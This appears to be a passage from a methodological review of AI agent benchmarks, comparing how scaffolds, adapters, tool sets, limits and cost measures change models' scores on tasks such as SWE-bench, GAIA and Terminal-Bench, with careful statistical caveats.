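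The gap was much larger on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-agent scaffold beat the general scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 27 points on average. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 42% in the general scaffold, but GPT-4.1 dropped from 44% to 2%. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 46% to zero, in a run that cost $586, and would have ranked last if the general scaffold had been the standard. Because o3 solved 23 of the tasks in SWE-agent, something in the general scaffold, perhaps the format it requires for actions, must have kept o3's work from succeeding.

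HAL's developers conclude that general scaffolds give up substantial accuracy in return for working on many benchmarks, but their results are mixed. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, the specialised scaffold beat the general one in all seven comparisons. On GAIA, the general scaffold beat the specialised one, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, in six of nine. The main analysis leaves GAIA out because the general scaffold had not run with every model. The developers also dropped a planned third comparison, on TAU-bench, after reading logs and finding test examples in the specialised scaffold's prompt.

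For Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, HAL's developers tested two specialised scaffolds. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library. They illustrate the effect of scaffolds on cost with SeeAct running GPT-5, which cost $171, and Browser-Use running Claude Sonnet 4, which cost $1,577. That is nine times as much for a pass rate two points lower. But the model differs as well as the scaffold, so the scaffold cannot take credit for the whole gap. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

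| | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

Browser-Use cost about four times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5 and six times as much with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3 points higher in Browser-Use, while GPT-5 scored 10 points lower. All four Claude configurations scored higher in Browser-Use, and all the OpenAI configurations except GPT-4.1 (four of five) scored 10 to 13 points higher in SeeAct. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a gap between two scores on 300 tasks is under 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. These results are much better evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds than the six reversals in the grid of three models and three scaffolds.

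### Whether a converted benchmark is still the same test

A common evaluation layer is useful only if each benchmark still measures the same thing when run through it. Shi and colleagues report that changing the prompt template, base image or scoring script can shift scores by several points even when the tasks stay the same, so they check each adapter in two ways.

One way to check a converted benchmark is to run its reference solutions through the converted tests. All 165 solutions pass for GAIA, and 99.2% pass for SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate is lower for SWE-bench Pro, at 97%, because 15 reference patches are invalid and 9 tasks time out. It is 87% for GSO, which asks agents to make code faster, because the speed of the reference solutions varies from run to run.

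The other is a parity check, in which the same agent, with the same model, prompt and settings, attempts the original and the converted version, usually three times each. Shi and colleagues compute the mean of each set of k runs and its standard error, s/√k, where s is the standard deviation between runs. The adapter passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. If they don't, the developers look for the fault and run the check again.

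Parity checks of this kind catch large faults that affect many tasks, but a pass is limited evidence that two versions match. The margin grows with the noise, so a less precise check is easier to pass. Many checks also cover only a sample. The GAIA check used all 165 questions, but the SWE-bench Pro check used 100 of 731 tasks, and the check for CyberGym, a security benchmark, used 10 of 1,507. For some benchmarks, the developers linked the original to Harbor's version through two comparisons. With QuixBugs, a set of 80 short programs with one faulty line each, Claude Code ran the original and an earlier Terminal-Bench version, and Codex then ran the Terminal-Bench version and Harbor's, so no single agent ran both the original and Harbor's version.

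GAIA2, a successor to GAIA, shows how both checks can miss a fault. Its tasks take place in simulated apps, where new events occur while the agent is working. All 800 reference solutions passed, and so did the parity check on 100 tasks. But reviewers later examined four GAIA2 tasks and found that the adapter never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. The fault may have gone unnoticed earlier because the parity check used GAIA2's own agent, while the later evaluation used command-line agents.

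Some adapters change the test on purpose. Many of the benchmarks in Harbor were written as questions for a bare model, and the adapter lets an agent answer them using tools and code. This substantially raises scores on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. For such benchmarks, Shi and colleagues first add an agent to the original and then compare it with Harbor's version. A pass shows that the two agent versions agree, but not how either relates to the published scores of bare models. The adapter for MMAU changes the test even more. MMAU tests understanding of speech, music and environmental sounds, but in Harbor another model first turns the recordings into text, so the agent under test never receives the audio.

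A faithful copy of a benchmark can also preserve its mistakes. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks in Harbor's collection as broken. One SWE-bench Pro task, for instance, requires particular labels and log messages that are missing from its instructions. In other cases, the adapter's developers fixed errors in the benchmark. They made 11 corrections to the scoring script of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark. These improve the test but make its scores harder to compare with published ones.

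### One scaffold for every benchmark

For UniACE, Zhu and colleagues converted seven benchmarks and ran 15 models on them in more than 400,000 attempts. They represent each benchmark as sets of instructions, tools and environments, and keep its criteria for success. The scaffold's general instructions, tool-calling method and error handling are the same throughout. The team then compared some of their scores with those the benchmarks' developers had reported for the same models.

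Of the 46 scores in this comparison, 24 rose and 22 fell, often by a lot. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on AgentBench's database tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of this gain to structured tool calls, which replaced a text format that the original scaffold often failed to parse. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Each of the 23 subject areas has results for two models, and their ranking reversed in six.

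The most striking reversal was on TAU-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 20.0%, but in UniACE it scored 28.7% to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 55.7%. After reading some of the logs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke their format. GPT-3.5 Turbo also outscored two much newer models on the same tasks, Gemini 3 Flash (24.4%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (41.7%). It is more plausible that the shared scaffold suits GPT-3.5 Turbo unusually well, or the others unusually badly, than that GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most capable of the four.

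UniACE's scores differ from the original ones in more than the scaffold. Other teams produced the original scores at other times. UniACE also uses Gemini 3 Flash wherever a benchmark needs a judge, and that model is newer than the benchmarks. TAU-bench needs no judge, so the new judge can't explain the retail reversal, but a change in the model that plays the customer might have contributed.

A setting as simple as the step limit can favour one model. UniACE allows 20 steps per agent, and running out of steps accounts for 32% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 24.5% of DeepSeek V3.2's. A higher limit would probably help these two more than models that rarely reach it.

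### Live pages, saved pages and shared tools

Two of UniACE's benchmarks depend on web pages that can change or disappear. Zhu and colleagues ran them once on the live web and once on saved copies of the benchmarks' reference sources, which they had checked by hand. The scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Benchmark and model | Original | UniACE, live web | UniACE, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
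| BFCL web search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench research, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench research, GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), moving Qwen3 from the original software to UniACE barely changed its score, while using saved web pages added 34.5 points. On MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o mini and Llama both dropped by more than 50 points on the live web. Saved pages recovered most of the points GPT-4o mini lost but few of Llama's. UniACE's list of 46 score changes uses the saved-page results for both benchmarks, so almost all of Qwen3's apparent 36.5-point gain on BFCL comes from the saved pages.

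Live pages were sometimes missing, blocked the agent's software or were full of advertisements, and a failure in those cases is weak evidence about the model. But the saved collection is easier to search, because it consists of sources that the benchmark lists as relevant. Qwen3 read about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and 17,000 with saved pages. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gap to an unstable web. Saved pages make a test repeatable but leave out part of the work of finding information.

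General AgentBench varies the tools available to agents. Li and colleagues tested ten models on 496 tasks, first with only the tools made for each kind of task and then with all the tools combined. They reasoned that real users don't announce what kind of task they will set. Every model's average score fell, with relative drops ranging from 7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 31% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). GPT-5's score fell from 60% to 32% on τ²-bench but stayed at 64% on MathHay, a test of mathematical reasoning over long documents.

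The extra tools sometimes helped. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2% to 23.1%. Li and colleagues found that agents were using tools from other benchmarks. In one case, an agent looked up a model directly in Hugging Face's catalogue, whereas an ordinary web search had returned only superficial information. A shared tool list therefore tests whether an agent can pick the right tool from many, which the original benchmarks did not test.

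### Same software, same scaffold, same measure of success

People who call for "one framework" may want any of three things: the same software, the same scaffold or the same measure of success.

Evaluators already have common software for running different agents. Shi and colleagues used Harbor to run eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in Terminus 2 and in its developer's native scaffold, with three attempts per task. The roughly 300,000 attempts cost more than $300,000. Errors such as the one in GAIA2 remain, but outsiders can find them because everyone runs the same code and can read the same logs.

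A single scaffold can also be used on many benchmarks, as Terminus 2 was on 54 and UniACE on seven. Nobody has shown that such a scaffold suits all models equally, and results on Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 hard tasks from Harbor's benchmarks, suggest that Terminus 2 may not. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus 2, a difference of seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in their native scaffolds, by four tasks and two. Three models without a native scaffold in the test, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3, did slightly better in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the smaller gaps may be chance. One likely cause of the larger gaps is that Terminus 2 offers only a shell, with no built-in tools for images or the web. In their larger evaluation, Shi and colleagues nonetheless estimate that models matter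 more than scaffolds.

No framework has a common measure of success. In Harbor, every benchmark's tests go in the same place, but they measure different things: whether code passes, how much faster it runs, how well a formula fits new data, or whether another model grades an answer as acceptable. Harbor-Index converts all of these results to pass or fail. For speed tasks, it sets the threshold at the best result so far, so a pass can mean either answering a question correctly or beating the best earlier speed.

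Averages across benchmarks depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Li and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest model overall in General AgentBench, but their table has GPT-5 ahead by 47.1 to 45.0. The table's averages give equal weight to four subject areas (search, coding, reasoning and tool use). If the seven benchmarks are weighted equally instead, Claude leads by 48.0 to 45.9. Both calculations use the same scores from the same software, and neither weighting is more correct.

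### Cost, time and reliability beside accuracy

HAL's developers plot accuracy against cost instead of combining them into one number. They mark the Pareto frontier, the agents that no alternative beats on accuracy for the same money. The alternatives include random mixtures of agents, such as sending 30% of tasks to one agent and the rest to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 per million input tokens, was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15, was on it for one of the eight it was tested on.

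These results go out of date when prices change, and the price of o3 had already fallen by 80% since its release. Counting tokens instead of dollars puts Claude Opus 4.1 on three frontiers, but token counts aren't perfectly comparable either, because each company's models divide text into tokens differently. SWE-agent reuses stored input to save money, but HAL calculated its cost at full price and so overstated it. This weakens part of HAL's finding that the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, although the 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard do not involve SWE-agent.

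Cost per solved task is a misleading measure of agents. On CORE-Bench Hard, the open model GPT-OSS-120B in the general scaffold reproduced 4 papers for $2.05, or 51 cents each. Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent reproduced 23 for $412, or about $18 each. The weaker agent scores 35 times better on this measure, mainly because it is cheap to run and the measure ignores the papers it fails to reproduce.

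A buyer needs to know the price of each additional success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning reproduced 17 papers in the general scaffold for $66. Switching to Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent would add six papers for an extra $346, or about $58 each. Accuracy and cost can be measured on the same scale only after someone decides how much a reproduced paper is worth, and that value differs between users.

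Time is harder to measure than cost. HAL records how long each attempt takes, but its developers do not consider the figures reliable, because hundreds of simultaneous attempts share the same providers' rate limits. Running tasks one at a time would fix this, but evaluations that now take hours would again take weeks. Zhu and colleagues report times in seconds for every model in UniACE, but some models ran on the researchers' own servers and others on commercial ones, so differences in the times partly reflect differences in the servers.

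Reliability is the easiest of the three to report alongside accuracy, since pass^k (success in all of k attempts) is also a percentage. Measuring it only requires more runs, but these can be expensive. HAL's developers took most measurements only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, and they skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web after estimating that it would cost $20,000. Harbor's three attempts per task are enough to estimate pass^3, but not pass^8.

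## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

Software such as Harbor or Inspect lets an experimenter change the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. Across four such experiments from 2026, the largest effect on a single model's score was 28 percentage points, and the smallest was under one point.

### Three ways of organising the work on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 (the easiest of three levels) and 86 from Level 2. Each agent attempted each question three times. Starace published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data (pre-registration), which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

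The baseline was the ReAct loop that comes with Inspect's version of GAIA. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, and then, in a separate role, judges the answer and can send the work back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then starts a fresh conversation and follows the plan. The same model plays every role. The Level 2 pass rates below are percentages and exclude runs that ended because of a software fault.

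| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The gap of 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 is the largest in the experiment, but it shrinks to 14 points if runs that ended because of a software error count as failures. The error occurred when an agent failed to fetch a web page and Anthropic's servers returned an error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognise. This ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds.

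Counting the affected runs as failures is too harsh, because some would have succeeded. Leaving them out means assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is probably too generous. The fault tended to occur after Inspect had removed earlier tool calls to save space, so these runs were long and their questions were probably hard. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

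The way each scaffold organises the work also doesn't account for the whole gap. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, but the baseline kept its own. It had a browser that the agent steers from page to page, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. On Level 2, the baseline agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 in the planning scaffolds. Part of that difference may be because browsing a site takes more steps than searching the web.

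The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the control loop and its prompts. Opus's scores in the two were within about 1 point of each other. The experiment cannot show whether both kinds of planning helped Opus equally or the search tool helped and the planning did little. The loop clearly mattered for other models. Haiku scored 26 points lower in planner-then-executor than in planner-actor-rater (95% interval 17 to 36), and Gemini scored 11 points higher (95% interval 4 to 19). Haiku may have scored lower because planner-then-executor never revises a bad plan.

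Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's models fit this prediction on Level 1, where the gaps between best and worst scaffold were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction. But the Level 2 gaps for Sonnet and Opus both involve the baseline, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the predicted order. Gemini's 11-point gap does not fit the prediction. The prediction failed as stated, but the experiment does not show that stronger models depend more on the control loop.

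Published scores on SWE-bench Verified are also weak evidence that the choice of scaffold affects newer models less. Guo and colleagues list results from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The evidence is weak because different teams produced these scores with different settings.

The measure Starace used, the best score minus the worst, can never be negative, so chance alone makes it positive even if all the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5 on Level 2 it is 5.8 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 13.2, even though the interval for the difference between every pair of scaffolds includes zero.

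### Claude Code and Codex against plainer scaffolds

The baseline on GAIA was a general loop that nobody had tuned for the models. A developer's native scaffold might do better still. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared Claude Code and Codex with the scaffolds it normally uses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

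METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes an expert two hours, and it may finish in much less time.

To calculate the horizon, METR (2026) fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

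p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The suite consists of families of similar tasks, and METR gives less weight to tasks from large families.

A different selection of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again to each sample. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. A conventional test would require a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%, so neither difference is significant, although the second leans towards Triframe.

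These results make a large advantage for the native scaffolds unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one. The slope of the curve can be used to convert time horizons roughly into pass rates. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of slightly over one hour. On such a curve, doubling the horizon adds only about 10 points to the pass rate on tasks near the horizon, and lengthening it by half adds about 6. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for instance, puts Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR usually draws the samples for each model separately. If it did the same for each scaffold here, chance differences between the samples could hide a difference of several points.

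In an earlier change of software, METR moved from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect. It ran five models in both and compared their scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because of its scaffold and prompts. This paired comparison detected a difference for o3 even though o3's horizons in the two frameworks, 94 and 78 minutes, were well within each other's intervals. After METR revised the task suite, the two horizons were nearly identical, at 116 and 119 minutes.

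METR checked whether its tests had been unfair to the native scaffolds. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. METR also corrected scores where the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Other disadvantages remained. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. People mostly use these products interactively, but the test agents worked alone. METR also notes that a related model, GPT-5-Codex, might have worked better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

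### Similar pass rates and a doubtful gap in tokens

Vats and Golev compared three open-source scaffolds on both cost and success. They used two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, and 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. Each agent had one attempt per task, with a 15-minute limit.

| | Qwen: pass rate | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: pass rate | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
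|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in pass rate, 8 points, is four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer successes for four of the six agents, which would make the largest difference 10 points. The experiment may also understate how much scaffolds normally differ, because all three received nearly the same general instructions, including a shared guide to building, debugging and testing software, which developers would usually write for themselves.

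The 40-fold gap in tokens between OpenCode and Goose, which Vats and Golev consider robust, may partly reflect differences in how tokens were counted. Goose took 18 to 25 turns per task, so its totals come to only about 560 to 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. The instructions alone could exceed Goose's figure, and a scaffold normally sends them with the whole history at every step. The counts for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include stored input that the model provider reuses, whereas Goose reports a single total with no breakdown. That total may leave out most of the text Goose sends repeatedly.

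OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK count tokens in the same way, and the difference in their token use is much smaller. Per solved task, OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found similarly moderate differences when they compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold that gives the model only a shell. Depending on the model, the most expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and four times as much as the cheapest.

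### Three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks

An experiment with 50 tasks can't reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used 642 tasks. They made their benchmark by repairing or removing the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models in mini-swe-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, two scaffolds with tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of all tasks each agent solved and, in brackets, how many of the 51 hardest it solved.

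| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

GLM-5.3's scores differ by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The 95% interval for Inkling's gap between Pi and OpenCode is 4.7 to 10.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Dan and colleagues also split the variance in individual outcomes (success or failure) by source. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. The other 65% is unexplained. Each agent attempted each task only once, so this remainder mixes luck with any strengths or weaknesses an agent has on particular tasks.

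A share of 0.3% can still reflect a noticeable difference between scaffolds, because most of the variance in single outcomes would exist whatever the scaffold. About 94% of the attempts succeeded, which gives each outcome a variance of about 0.057, or 570 squared percentage points. The scaffold's share is about 1.7 squared points. Taking the square root shows that the scaffolds' average scores typically lay 1.3 points from the overall mean. The same calculation gives 3.9 points for the models.

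These shares are not comparable with the 88% that Zhang and colleagues attributed to the scaffold in their grid, because that figure is a share of the variance in average scores, which excludes differences between tasks. Scaling the three relevant shares from SWE-Bench Pro V2 to add up to 100% gives 80% for the model, 9% for the scaffold and 11% for the interaction between them. The two results still disagree, partly because only one team picked models with nearly equal scores.

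High scores leave little room for a scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, the gap between Inkling's best and worst scaffolds grows to 11 tasks, or 22 percentage points. But GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every scaffold, leaving seven or eight unsolved, so a lack of room to improve does not explain why its scores barely changed.

Changing the scaffold affected Kimi K3's token use more than its pass rate. The model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

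### Why the effects range from one point to 28

Chance can account for disagreements between small effects. Liu and Han tested this by rerunning the same agents unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model changed 26%. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. By that standard, Vats and Golev's 50 tasks were too few to establish an 8-point effect. But chance does not explain the largest gap on GAIA, whose interval is 21 to 36 points without the faulty runs and 7 to 22 with them counted as failures.

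**Limits on the agents.** A limit can create a scaffold effect if it stops agents more often in one scaffold than in another. Liu and Han found an example with Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on 445 tasks. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, 33 of which failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit on 73 tasks where it had caused trouble, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase supports this explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

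Other limits made less difference. METR's extra tokens did not help Claude Code, and mini-swe-agent did about as well as OpenCode on SWE-Bench Pro V2 even though it stops any command after 30 seconds. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, Goose and OpenHands-SDK had a limit of 40 turns and OpenCode had none. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns, but nobody tested how an equal limit would affect its pass rate.

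**Faulty connections to the benchmark.** A scaffold can also score badly because the experimenter has not connected it properly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a test in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The difference exceeds any effect in the four experiments. Dan and colleagues had to repair some containers before Pi and OpenCode would install, and METR had to correct scores for misplaced spaces. Without these fixes, both would have recorded technical faults as effects of the scaffold.

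**Different tools.** The GAIA experiment tests this explanation only in part. It shows that changing the loop while keeping the tools can matter a lot for Haiku and Gemini and very little for Opus, but not what the search tool contributed, because Starace never ran the ReAct loop with it. On coding tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks when they removed either Claude Code's editing tools or its shell. But the agent could still edit files with whichever remained, whereas an agent that searches the web badly may have no other way to find a fact.

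Differences in baseline quality are a plausible cause of the differing results, although none of the four experiments varied baseline quality on its own. Starace used an unmodified default as the baseline. METR chooses scaffolds on a separate set of tasks. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, and these were the scaffolds it used for the comparison. Claude Code and Codex were therefore compared with stronger baselines than the planning scaffolds on GAIA were.

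A simple scaffold can perform as well as a more elaborate one. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo did gain 7 points on SWE-bench when SWE-agent's interface replaced a plain shell. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-swe-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi, using four newer models and 58 sequences of programming requests. None of the 12 switches from mini-swe-agent improved the pass rate, and five clearly lowered it. Newer models may need less help from a special interface, though no experiment has compared old and new models in the same set of scaffolds.

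Using the developer's own scaffold does not reliably improve a model's score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested tool-using agents on 570 cases. A DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in its native scaffold than in Inspect, while a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its own.

**Different tasks.** For some models, the gap between scaffolds is larger on harder tasks. With the faulty runs excluded, the gap for Opus grew from 3 points on GAIA's Level 1 to 28 on Level 2, and Inkling's gap was about three times as large on the hardest coding tasks as on the full set. The effect of the kind of task is less certain. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheets and data analysis as well as coding. On spreadsheets, the scaffolds differed by at most 2 points. On data analysis, Claude Code had the highest score in one run and the lowest in the next. Small scaffold effects therefore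 also occur outside code repair. But these agents had no web access, so the results do not show whether web research is unusually sensitive to the scaffold, as the GAIA results might suggest.

To save money, Starace disabled the reasoning that models can do before they answer. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may replace some of this reasoning, so planning scaffolds might help less when reasoning is on. Starace did not test this. Liu and Han switched reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their 45 hard tasks. Its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-swe-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Eleven points is only five tasks, so the result is suggestive at best.

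Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of model. On 445 tasks, OpenCode was the worst of Liu and Han's three scaffolds for Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-swe-agent by under 2 points. On the 45 hard tasks, its lead with DeepSeek was 14 points. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, covers many more models. For the 18 models that ran in all five of its scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.3 points. That is closer to a typical figure than 28 points or 1 point, although picking the best and worst of five scores exaggerates the gap.

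## Experiments that cross many models with many scaffolds

If each scaffold changed every model's score by the same amount, the models would rank the same under every scaffold, and the best scaffold for one model would be the best for all. Testing a single model cannot show whether this happens, but testing several models with each of several scaffolds can. Several experiments from 2026 do this on a larger scale than Zhang and colleagues, who counted six reversals in a grid of three models and three scaffolds.

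### Claude against GPT in four scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of OpenHands, PI, DeepSeek Harness and a coding agent they built with the openJiuwen agent framework. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They tested these 22 pairings on three benchmarks, for a total of 66 configurations. TUA-Bench has 120 tasks of general command-line work. They used 99 tasks from ALE-CLI, which covers professional workflows, and 63 from Terminal-Bench 4.

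In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and GPT solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The table shows Claude's lead over GPT in percentage points, which is negative where GPT was ahead.

| | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4.2 | −0.7 | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | −1.0 | −5.4 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | −5.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| PI | −7.2 | −8.2 | −30.2 |

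The standard error of a gap on 63 tasks is about 6 points by Wang's rule of thumb. Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could therefore be luck, but GPT's 30-point lead in PI is too large to be. The experiment establishes that most or all of GPT's advantage disappears in OpenHands, but not that Claude is the better model there.

On all three benchmarks, Claude did best relative to GPT in OpenHands, followed by openJiuwen, DeepSeek Harness and PI. If all 24 possible orders of the four scaffolds were equally likely, the three benchmarks would agree only once in 576 times. Each agent had only one counted attempt per task, so this agreement is more convincing than any single gap between the two models.

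Judging from the logs, one reason may be that PI's shell sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can use up the whole attempt. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its shell calls in PI. Kimi K3 set no limit in a TUA-Bench task about moving a text box in an image, where it started GIMP, an image editor, with a script that left the program waiting for input. In PI, Kimi received no output and ran out of time after 40 minutes. In openJiuwen, the shell reported a timeout after 300 seconds, and Kimi then worked out that the script lacked a command to quit, checked the finished image and passed.

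Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was leaving out a required part of the edit command. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. Across the three, it did better there than in its next-best scaffold on 55 tasks and worse on 27, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. For two of the benchmarks, Li and colleagues changed openJiuwen so that it shows the model how much time is left before each call is made. This may explain part of the advantage.

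### Reversals that hold in both directions

A ranking reverses between two scaffolds only if each model is really ahead in one of them. In many reported reversals, only one lead is established. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified four times each. MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode, but trailed it by 30.6% to 36.1% in Codex. MiniMax's 31-point lead in OpenCode is clear, but DeepSeek's 6-point lead in Codex could be chance.

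Very small samples may not be enough to show that scaffolds affect scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 TAU-bench tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points across scaffolds, a difference of only four tasks, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was not statistically significant for any model.

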